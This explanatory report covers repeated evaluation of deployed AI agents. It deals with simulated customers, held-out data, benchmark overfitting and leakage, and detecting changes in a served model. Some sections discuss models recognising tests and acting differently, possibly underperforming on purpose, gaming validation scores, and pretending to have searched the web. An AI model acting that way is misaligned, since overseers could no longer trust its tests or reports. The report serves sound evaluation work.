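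A judge that runs on a provider's endpoint can drift like any other hosted model. To detect this, the shop can have the judge re-mark the same stored conversations before each run. If the verdicts have changed, the shop has to correct for that before comparing the agent's results.

To set a baseline, the shop runs every task several times, because the agent and the simulated customer both vary between runs. Running 200 tasks five times each produces 1,000 conversations. Suppose 20 of them fail. If four tasks failed every time, the agent has specific weaknesses that someone can probably fix. If 20 tasks failed once each, the failures are closer to chance, and a later run will probably produce a different set.

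The baseline also depends on which model simulates the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent the same and changed only the customer's model, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the agent's success rate on *τ-bench*'s retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. A shop that upgraded its simulator between two runs could easily mistake such a change for an improvement in the agent. It can't always avoid upgrading, because providers retire models. When it does upgrade, it should run both the old and new simulators with the same agent and start a new baseline.

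Singapore AISI suggests two ways to set limits. Some failures are unacceptable however rare, so a single case requires a fix and a new test. For the rest, the organisation can compare the system with an earlier version, with human staff or with similar systems. Nubank sets its criterion before each round and compares every candidate with the same baseline version. In one round, the baseline transferred customers to human staff unnecessarily in 22.4% of simulated conversations. One of four revised versions lowered the rate to 16.0%, and the other three raised it to between 28.8% and 34.0%. Nubank uses its testbed to screen changes before release, but a team could run the same comparison every month on a version already in use.

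The shop also needs to update its list of tasks. If a customer receives two refunds because the payment tool timed out and the agent tried again, the shop should add a task in which the tool times out. It should also keep a set of old tasks unchanged as anchor items and report their results separately, since otherwise a higher failure rate might only mean that the new tasks are harder.

### Putting distribution shift into the test

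If the shop wrote its tasks from the same conversations it used to improve the agent, a good result mainly shows that the agent handles familiar cases. To test for distribution shift, the shop has to keep all the data from one device, group of people, place or period out of development and use it only in the test.

*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers trained neural networks to locate a person from a smartphone's magnetic sensor, using recordings made by two people who carried three phones through a historic silver mine in Germany. The model had to choose among 95 classes, most of which combined a stretch of about 25 metres with a walking direction. The researchers trained 112 configurations under each of three ways of dividing the recordings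 between training and testing.

| Test data | Median precision | Median overstatement by the random split |
|---|---|---|
| A random share of the same recordings | 0.992 | – |
| A phone absent from training | 0.797 | 0.14 |
| A person and a phone absent from training | 0.532 | 0.41 |

Precision here is the share of correct predictions among all predictions of a given class, averaged over the classes. The last column is the median of the differences within each configuration, so it does not exactly equal the difference between the medians. For a typical configuration, testing on a random split would have overstated precision on a new person by 0.41.

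The random split looked so good partly because of leakage. The models worked on overlapping windows of the recordings, and at the finest setting neighbouring windows shared 99.86% of their data. A random split therefore put near-copies of most test windows into the training data. The shop would make the same mistake if it tuned its agent on some messages from a conversation and tested it on others from the same conversation.

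The random split was also a poor guide for choosing a model. Configurations that used only the total strength of the magnetic field failed under every split. Among the rest, the ranking on the random split was unrelated to the ranking with a new phone or person. For the most useful types of input, adding the phone's orientation improved results on the random split but worsened them under shift. In a second mine, the best precision fell in the same order, from 0.999 on the random split to 0.826 with a new phone and 0.611 with a new person, although the researchers could not fully separate the two changes there.

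A follow-up test in the silver mine took place 34 months after the first recordings, using a phone model that had not been on sale during training. The person whose recordings had been held out carried the phone. Only 42 of the 95 classes were still accessible. On these, the models with the best type of input reached a median precision of 0.42, compared with 0.66 in the original test with a new person. Chance would give about 0.02.

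The fall has several possible causes besides the passage of time. The physical markers were gone, so the team had to reconstruct where each stretch began, and the new phone's sensor may have behaved differently. Some models also placed over 40% of their predictions in parts of the mine that were no longer accessible. Their precision on the accessible parts looked respectable because it excluded these errors. A shop could have the same problem if its agent kept recommending a product it no longer sold and the test covered only current products.

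These numbers are for magnetic positioning and don't predict how far a language model's performance would fall. But a customer service agent's performance can similarly vary with the people who use it. Seshadri and colleagues had volunteers carry out 18 retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A testbed whose simulated customers all write standard English would miss this gap.

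The shop could therefore hold out customers who write in a particular dialect, the refund rules of a country it plans to enter, or conversations from after its last edit to the system prompt. It can keep this data out of its own development work, but it usually cannot know what data the provider used to train the model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* reduces the risk that a model was trained on the test data by testing volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment.

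### The UK's simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a cyberattack testbed called "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, so an unfinished attempt still shows how far a model got.

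*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from AISI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* from May. The model's name had not changed, so an evaluator who waited for the next model release would still have been relying on the April result.

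Ten attempts show that a model can complete the attack, which may be enough for a decision about a dangerous capability, but they are too few to measure precisely how often it succeeds. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate between 7% and 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate between 26% and 88% (exact 95% intervals). Fisher's exact test for the difference gives p = 0.37, so chance could easily explain it. To have an 80% probability of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint.

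A real improvement is more likely because the newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. In both months, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Performance was still improving at that limit, so a later run with a higher limit could show a higher success rate even if the model had not changed.

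The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones because they have no active defenders and models are not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, and draws no conclusion about well-defended ones. AISI plans to add defences, partly because the strongest models will soon all do too well on the undefended networks for the results to distinguish between them.

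### Tests built from real conversations

Testers can also take their tasks from real use. OpenAI builds its production benchmarks around difficult cases that its earlier models handled badly. In the system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI cautions that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a benchmark can show whether a model has improved on hard cases, but not how often users will encounter failures.

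*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a new model will misbehave once it is released. The researchers randomly sampled ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this use of their data. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The researchers work at OpenAI and were assessing their own method.

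These tests look much more like ordinary use, so a model is less likely to answer them differently. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, it classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, but 5.1% of the regenerated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) also compares test transcripts with transcripts of real use, to find out whether models recognize a test by its task or by its artificial surroundings.

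The forecasts were useful mainly when behaviour changed. Among kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the benchmark of difficult cases. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Many rates had barely changed. An organisation with a recent measurement of real use may therefore gain little from a new forecast unless something important has changed.

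GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest forecasting errors to differences between the test environment and the real service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. A test that uses real conversations is therefore still unrealistic if its tools and settings don't match those of the real service.

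The study also offers some evidence for testing between releases. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when OpenAI introduced the next. The models themselves may not have changed during those periods, since OpenAI also edited system prompts and made other adjustments. But a single measurement at release would have missed this variation whatever its cause.

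The shop could use the same method with its own records if privacy rules allow it. It would have to restore the order database to its state at that point in each conversation, because the agent might look up the order again. OpenAI tried to solve a similar problem for coding agents by having a language model imitate the tools. When the model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services, the imitation became hard to detect. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

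A regenerated reply also shows only the agent's next step. If the new agent refuses a refund that the old one granted, the stored conversation does not contain the customer's reaction to the refusal. The method is likely to miss rare failures too. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so the shop still needs tasks designed to provoke such failures.

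Outside researchers rarely have access to recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to spot large differences, at least for OpenAI's models, but too rough to check a strict limit.

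### Simulated customers and real ones

Simulated customers in a testbed may not react to the agent as real people would. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models, all playing the customer in *τ-bench*'s 165 tasks. The models were too cooperative. They gave all the relevant information at the start, rarely seemed unsure and tended not to object to the agent's mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 0–100 scale of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Models with greater general ability were not reliably better at playing customers.

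The errors go in both directions. Seshadri and colleagues found that, of the tasks the agent had never completed with a simulated customer, it completed 30.8% with real Americans. On tasks that it had completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The shop therefore cannot correct its results by subtracting a fixed amount.

A testbed is usually better at comparing two versions of a system than at predicting a failure rate, but it can also misrank them. Alcobaça and colleagues compared simulated and real results for four versions of Nubank's agent. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, but with only four versions, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

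In live tests at Nubank, an agent developed with the simulator resolved 4.9 percentage points more sessions without customers asking for human help than its predecessor did, and customers were much more willing to recommend the service. The tests included no agent developed over the same period without the simulator, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the simulator. Several of the authors work for Nubank, and two work for the company that makes the simulator.

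Nubank's testbed also doesn't test the real tools, because it simulates them. It will not catch a slowdown in the bank's card system or an order recorded twice. The refund shop would have the same gap with its payment service, and would need live monitoring or separate technical tests to cover it.

### Keeping the testbed isolated

A testbed can itself cause harm if the system inside it can reach the outside world. In 2026, misconfigured cyber evaluations of Anthropic's models, which were meant to run in a controlled setting, reached the systems of real organisations and exposed people who had no part in the tests. Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations for a time.

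Singapore AISI advises evaluators to isolate the environment so that tests cannot unexpectedly affect live systems or connected services. Isolation conflicts somewhat with realism, because the easiest way to make a tool behave realistically is to connect the real one. Williams and colleagues warn that an unreleased model with access to live systems could leak data or cause damage during testing. As a compromise, they let the tool simulator consult read-only versions of real services. This prevents the test from changing records, but private data can still leak if the simulator passes it on.

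For the refund agent, the shop should use invented customers, a payment tool that cannot move money, and login details that work only inside the testbed. It should check these safeguards before the first run and again whenever someone adds a tool or changes the network. Under continuous validation, the testbed runs all year and engineers keep changing it, so a mistake has more opportunities to cause harm. An annual test is shorter, but a team that rebuilds the testbed each year can misconfigure it each time.

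## What happens to a test that is used repeatedly

An organisation can run its testbed every week, but each run may make the next one less informative. Test items can leak into a model's training data, and developers can tune a system until it does well on those items. Scores can reach the maximum. A model can also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Frequent testing clearly worsens only two problems, the leaking of test items and developers tuning the model to the test. Every run sends the items to the provider's servers, and the contract determines whether the provider may train on them. Every result that reaches the developers gives them another chance to tune the model. A model that can score 100% will do so whether it is tested annually or more often, and whether it recognises a test depends mainly on its training and on how realistic the test is.

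### Tuning to the score

Suppose the shop writes 20 versions of its agent's system prompt, all of which would fail 10% of the time with real customers. It runs each version on the same 200 tasks. By chance, some versions fail on fewer than 20 tasks and others on more. If their errors are independent, the best version will typically fail on only about 6% of the tasks. The shop will adopt that version expecting fewer failures, but it will still fail 10% of the time with real customers.

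*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, a 2018 replication study, defines test set overfitting as the gap between accuracy on the test and accuracy on the underlying data distribution. Overfitting is adaptive when developers use earlier results to decide what to try next.

Scores alone can reveal a lot about a test's answers, as an extreme example shows. A test has 100 yes/no questions with secret answers, and a developer submits 25 answer sheets filled in at random. Each sheet gets about 50 answers right, give or take four. The developer reverses all the answers on any sheet that scores below 50, so the sheets now average about 54. A new sheet made from the majority answer to each question gets about 66 right, or about 79 if the developer starts with 101 random sheets. On new questions, the developer would still get only half right.

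### Limiting what developers learn

Evaluators can slow overfitting to a hidden test set, or holdout, by revealing less about it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes Thresholdout, a procedure for reusing a holdout. The developer can see a training set but not the holdout. When the developer asks how well a version performs, the procedure compares its results on the two sets. If they agree to within a threshold, the procedure returns the training result, which tells the developer very little about the holdout. If they differ by more, the version has probably overfitted the training data, and the procedure returns the holdout result with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the procedure stops answering any questions.

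The noise makes each answer slightly less accurate but also limits what the developer can learn about any single holdout item. The procedure can handle only a limited number of overfitted versions. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), that number grows with the square of the holdout's size, so a holdout ten times as large can handle about a hundred times as many.

A simpler method, based on Blum and Hardt's "Ladder", tells the developer only whether a version beat the best one so far. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) calculated the guarantee for a test with 5,000 items, up to 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. Only about 14 million patterns of "better" and "not better" can lead to the seventh improvement, which limits how much the test can influence that version. With 95% confidence, the first version's test accuracy is within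 2.4 percentage points of its true accuracy, and the seventh's is within 4.7. With 1,000 independent items, the same formula gives 5.3 and 10.5 points, far too wide for the shop's limit of 1 point. These are worst-case margins, and the actual errors are usually smaller.

Reporting several harms separately reveals more about the test, because a version can set a record on one harm without being the best overall. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that with a fixed number of criteria, the necessary test size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows in line with that logarithm, the necessary size grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

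Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by generating thousands of random rules for choosing between two existing models and combining them by majority vote, much like the answer sheets above. When the benchmarks reported only new overall records, the combined rule ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials on average. This share rose to 95% when the benchmarks reported the task scores of every rule that no earlier submission had dominated. The attacks show that this can happen, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often it happens in ordinary development.

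### How much overfitting happens in practice

The best-known evidence comes from image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, closely following the original procedures, after the old tests had been reused intensely for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). Newer models lost less than older ones, and each percentage point gained on an old test corresponded to more than one on the new test. Adaptive overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, because their developers had had the longest to tune them to the old tests. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

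*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives one explanation, which is that similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Picking the best of 20 similar prompts therefore involves less luck than picking the best of 20 unrelated ones. The shop's apparent improvement from 10% to 6% assumed independent errors, so it is close to a worst case.

Bertran and colleagues propose another explanation, that successful strategies are too short to contain much information about any particular test set. They had AI agents develop models for eight machine-learning tasks. Agents told only whether each attempt was an improvement did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. In a separate experiment, a new agent could largely reproduce a good result from a 32-token description, without seeing the validation data used to compare attempts. But when the researchers gave agents access to that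 data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, the agents overfitted. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data.

The number of runs therefore matters less than what developers do with the results. The venture fund runs its test weekly but can change little about its tool, so it has few chances to tune the tool to the test. The refund shop edits its agent all the time, so it depends more on its held-out tasks. Under the strict rule in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, a sample that someone has used to change an agent no longer counts as fresh for the changed version.

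### Leaked test items

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchmaxxing", or tuning to a benchmark without seeing its items, from "benchleaking", in which the items themselves enter the training data. To detect leaks, the researchers gave four base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval and their reference solutions, although none of these had been in the input. It also reproduced 85% of the questions and answers in OpenBookQA. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and zero.

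The researchers then counted every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. The adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked items without seeing them beforehand. But it also misses any item that a model learned from but did not reproduce word for word.

The evidence for finished products is weaker. Two coding agents scored 13 and 16 percentage points lower on altered versions of 89 familiar tasks, but the altered tasks may also have been harder. Stronger evidence comes from Kimi-K3.1-Pro, whose output included rules from the hidden tests in 9 of 63 tasks, although those rules were in neither its instructions nor its tool results. The same happened in only one task with its predecessor, Kimi-K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, and a model might produce some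 rules, such as standard vocal ranges in a music task, without having seen the tests.

### Annual suites age too

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. An organisation that adopted the test at launch and ran it once a year would have run it only twice before it was saturated.

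The first and last scores are not strictly comparable because the launch set had 50 problems and the corrected set that Astra took has 43. Epoch had already, in January 2026, found issues with two problems that affected earlier scores, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

A saturated test cannot show further improvement, which is a serious problem if evaluators use it to track a dangerous capability. It can still show deterioration, such as when the refund agent passes 99% of its tasks every week and then drops to 95%.

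Some tests fall out of use because people discover they were faulty from the start. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public code repositories. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some problems had tests that required a particular implementation, and others had tests that checked for features the task never mentioned.

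That is 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every other problem would score roughly 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Further gains would increasingly have required luck or knowledge of the hidden tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. When OpenAI probed one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem wording for some tasks.

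OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It later reported that the best models' scores on the public part of that benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it then audited SWE-bench Pro too.

### Private, rotating and dated items

Keeping test items private protects them from leaks and makes leaks easier to detect. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch used to test GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch keeps the other 20 to itself. If access to the problems had raised the score, the model should have done better on those 28. It solved 25% of them and 55% of Epoch's 20, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few problems, the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

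Private test items have drawbacks. Outsiders cannot find faulty ones, as they can with a public benchmark, and a model's provider receives a copy of each item when someone tests the model through the provider's endpoint. For publicly posted benchmarks, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, unique markers that help developers filter the items out of training data.

Some tasks have no known answer that could leak. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) presents a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. This approach requires that a computer can verify answers nobody knew beforehand, so it would not work for judging whether the refund agent treated a customer fairly.

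Rotating test items limits the damage from a leak because leaked items are eventually retired. *LiveBench* (2024) describes a benchmark of about 1,000 questions whose maintainers replace a sixth each month on average, so the whole set changes about every six months. They wait a month before publishing new questions, which keeps about a sixth of the set private at any time. The questions come from recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, and a program can mark the answers, according to *Position* (2026). Rotation does not stop developers from tuning to the current set. LiveBench is still a public leaderboard that reports several categories, and it was one of the four that Allouah and Duchi attacked.

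Dated items let an evaluator choose questions that a model cannot have seen in training. Every problem in the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench has the date of the contest it comes from, according to systems-analysis.ru, so an evaluator can use only problems published after the model's training cutoff. This requires an accurate cutoff date and a steady supply of new problems. The refund shop could date its tasks the same way if it draws them from recent customer conversations.

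### Separating harder items from a worse system

New items cost money to write, and a fall in the pass rate after a rotation may only mean that they are harder. Item response theory, a branch of statistics from educational testing, can separate this from a change in the system if the test includes anchor items. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that a system passes an item is

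P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Only the difference between θ and b affects the result, as *BRIDGE* (2026) notes for a closely related model. A fall in θ therefore looks exactly like a rise in b. Anchor items resolve this because their difficulty should be the same in every round.

Suppose the shop keeps one set of anchor tasks and replaces all its other tasks between January and June. Within each set, the tasks are about equally difficult.

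| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor tasks passed | 80% (odds of 4 to 1) | 75% (odds of 3 to 1) |
| Other tasks passed | 90% (odds of 9 to 1) | 80% (odds of 4 to 1) |

The agent must have changed, because the anchor tasks are the same and its odds of passing them fell from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. In the Rasch model, a change in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every item. If the shop had kept January's other tasks, the agent's odds on them would have fallen from 9 to 6.75, for a pass rate of 87%. The actual pass rate on the new tasks was 80%. So about 3 points of the 10-percentage-point fall come from the change in the agent, and about 7 come from harder tasks.

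The shop needs about 1,100 anchor conversations in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%, if each conversation counts as independent. The model also assumes that a single ability explains all the results, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out. If an agent has become better at handling payment errors but worse with insistent customers, that assumption fails, and the shop should analyse the two kinds of task separately.

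Anchors can also leak. Suppose the agent has not changed, but leaked answers raise its pass rate on the anchors from 80% to 90%, while new tasks of the same difficulty as the old ones give the same result as before. The odds of passing an anchor rise from 4 to 9, so the shop would wrongly conclude that the agent had improved and that the new tasks were harder. Leaks are especially misleading because they change all the affected items in the same direction. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which tests a method for choosing anchors across languages, treats such one-sided changes as the worst case. The shop can reduce the risk by keeping several groups of anchors, using some of them rarely, and checking whether the groups give the same result.

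The shop could also keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it on both the old and new tasks. If the unchanged model does worse on the new tasks, they are probably harder. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that two versions of a test can be linked this way, through common test-takers, as well as through common items.

Anchor items become less useful as models improve. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps an item as an anchor only if at least one reference model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time, since items that all models pass or all models fail provide little information about ability. When a new model's ability is outside the range of these anchors, the method generates items near the limit of what that model can do and places them on the existing scale.

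### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as coming from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model scored highest.

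These figures depend partly on the method. Changing the questions put to a model could change its AUROC by up to 0.08, and a transcript's rating depended partly on which model had written it. Because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, their results show whether a model can recognise a test, but not whether it does so unprompted during one.

Counting only the responses that mention being tested underestimates how often models recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activations of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, but for every model, at least 93.9% of responses to test prompts showed no sign of awareness in the text. The internal signal hardly predicted which responses would mention a test.

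The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another, on open-weight reasoning models, in which such changes had at most small effects on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and acting on it, but it studied the effect on behaviour in depth in only one model. The uncertainty already affects real evaluations. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one of Anthropic's models because the model so often mentioned being tested.

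Evaluation awareness is a form of distribution shift. The clues that reveal a test, such as invented names or an unusually tidy request, are part of the input. They are common in tests and rare in real use, so the input distribution, P(x), differs between the two from the start. Repeating the same test every week does not reduce this difference.

Test recognition can also produce false trends. Suppose a model fails on 4% of the requests it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises half of the test items, its measured failure rate is 2.5%. If its successor has the same two failure rates but recognises 90% of the items, the measured rate drops to 1.3%. The new model looks about twice as safe, but if both models classify all customer requests as real, both fail on 4% of them.

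If a model behaves better when tested, its measured failure rate is a minimum for the same requests in real use. Failing the test can therefore justify rejecting the system, but passing is not enough to justify approving it. The evaluator has to know whether testing makes the model behave better or worse. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave worse in a simulation because it recognises that its actions have no consequences.

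Dangerous capabilities are easier to establish. A model that completes a simulated cyberattack has the ability whether or not it suspected a test, but one that fails may have underperformed deliberately. Testers can run the same tasks with and without obvious clues that the model is being tested and measure the difference, although it may still recognise the subtler version. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also adjust its activations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers did this to a specially trained model so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

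Safeguards outside the model are easier to test because they do not depend on what the model recognises. A payment tool that blocks refunds above €200 will do so in both tests and real use if its settings are the same. To evaluate the agent's own choices, the shop also needs to check samples of real conversations.

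## Detecting that the served model has changed

Before the refund shop repeats its 1,000 test conversations, it can run a much cheaper check on whether the provider's endpoint still responds as it did at baseline. This check needs no correct answers, graders or simulated customers. The shop can run it every hour and use an alarm to trigger a full run of the testbed.

Frequent benchmark runs would also reveal many changes, but they cost more. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's method costs less than $1 a year per endpoint.

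### Why identical requests get different answers

Let P be the distribution of an endpoint's responses when the shop recorded its baseline, and Q the distribution now. (Both are versions of Q(r|x) in the formula for the failure rate.) The null hypothesis is P = Q, which means that every prompt is as likely to produce any given response now as it was then. The shop cannot observe P or Q, so it collects responses from both periods and measures how much they differ. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if P = Q. If it is very small, the shop concludes that the distribution has changed. A large p-value does not prove that P = Q, because a change may be too small to detect with that sample or may affect only prompts that the shop did not send.

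Responses vary even without a change, partly because the server picks each token at random. The model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, and the token's probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

At a high temperature, unlikely tokens have a better chance. Close to zero, the server almost always picks the token with the highest score.

The scores also fluctuate because servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different processors. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, the probabilities moved around a stable average. A tester who treated every difference as a change in the model would have had constant false alarms.

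### Log-probability tracking

Some endpoints return the logarithm of the probability of the likeliest tokens along with the token itself. Log-probability tracking uses these numbers as follows:

1. Send "x" several times in each period and request one token of output each time.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
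3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. The result is the test statistic, S.
5. Pool the responses, split them at random into two groups many times, and calculate S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with an S at least as large as the real one.

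Suppose the shop has four responses from each period, and the endpoint returns the same two tokens every time.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 |
| Today | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | −1.05, −1.03, −1.07, −1.05 |
| Difference between averages | 0.10 | 0.15 |

S is (0.10 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.125. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give an S this large, so p = 2/70 = 0.029.

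In this example, the probability of token A has fallen from about 61% to 55%. A shop that saw only the tokens would need about 1,150 responses from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level. With log probabilities, it would need only four, because each response would show the probability itself with only a little noise.

But the 5% level is far too lenient for an hourly check. A year has 8,760 hours, so the shop could expect about 438 false alarms.

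### How small a change it can detect

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some are fine-tuned (trained further) for 1 to 512 steps, with one real conversation per step. Others have some of their weights removed or random noise added to their weights. Applying the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters gave 290 variants.

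The researchers compared their method with two others. One asks the model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compares its accuracy on each. The other, from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compares longer responses token by token and raises an alarm if responses from different periods differ more than responses from the same period do.

| Method | Tokens per test (input, output) | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
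|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 28, 20 | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 210,000, 9,900 | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 29,000, 20,000 | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

AUC is the AUROC measure from the previous section, here applied to telling altered models from unaltered ones. The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the overall difference in accuracy between them is uncertain, but the difference in cost is not. Log-probability tracking also detected much smaller changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 and Model Equality Testing needed half.

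The yearly costs are based on prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, with one request per prompt every hour. Each test used ten responses per prompt from each period, so at that rate the shop would need ten hours to collect a new sample. Ten requests every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

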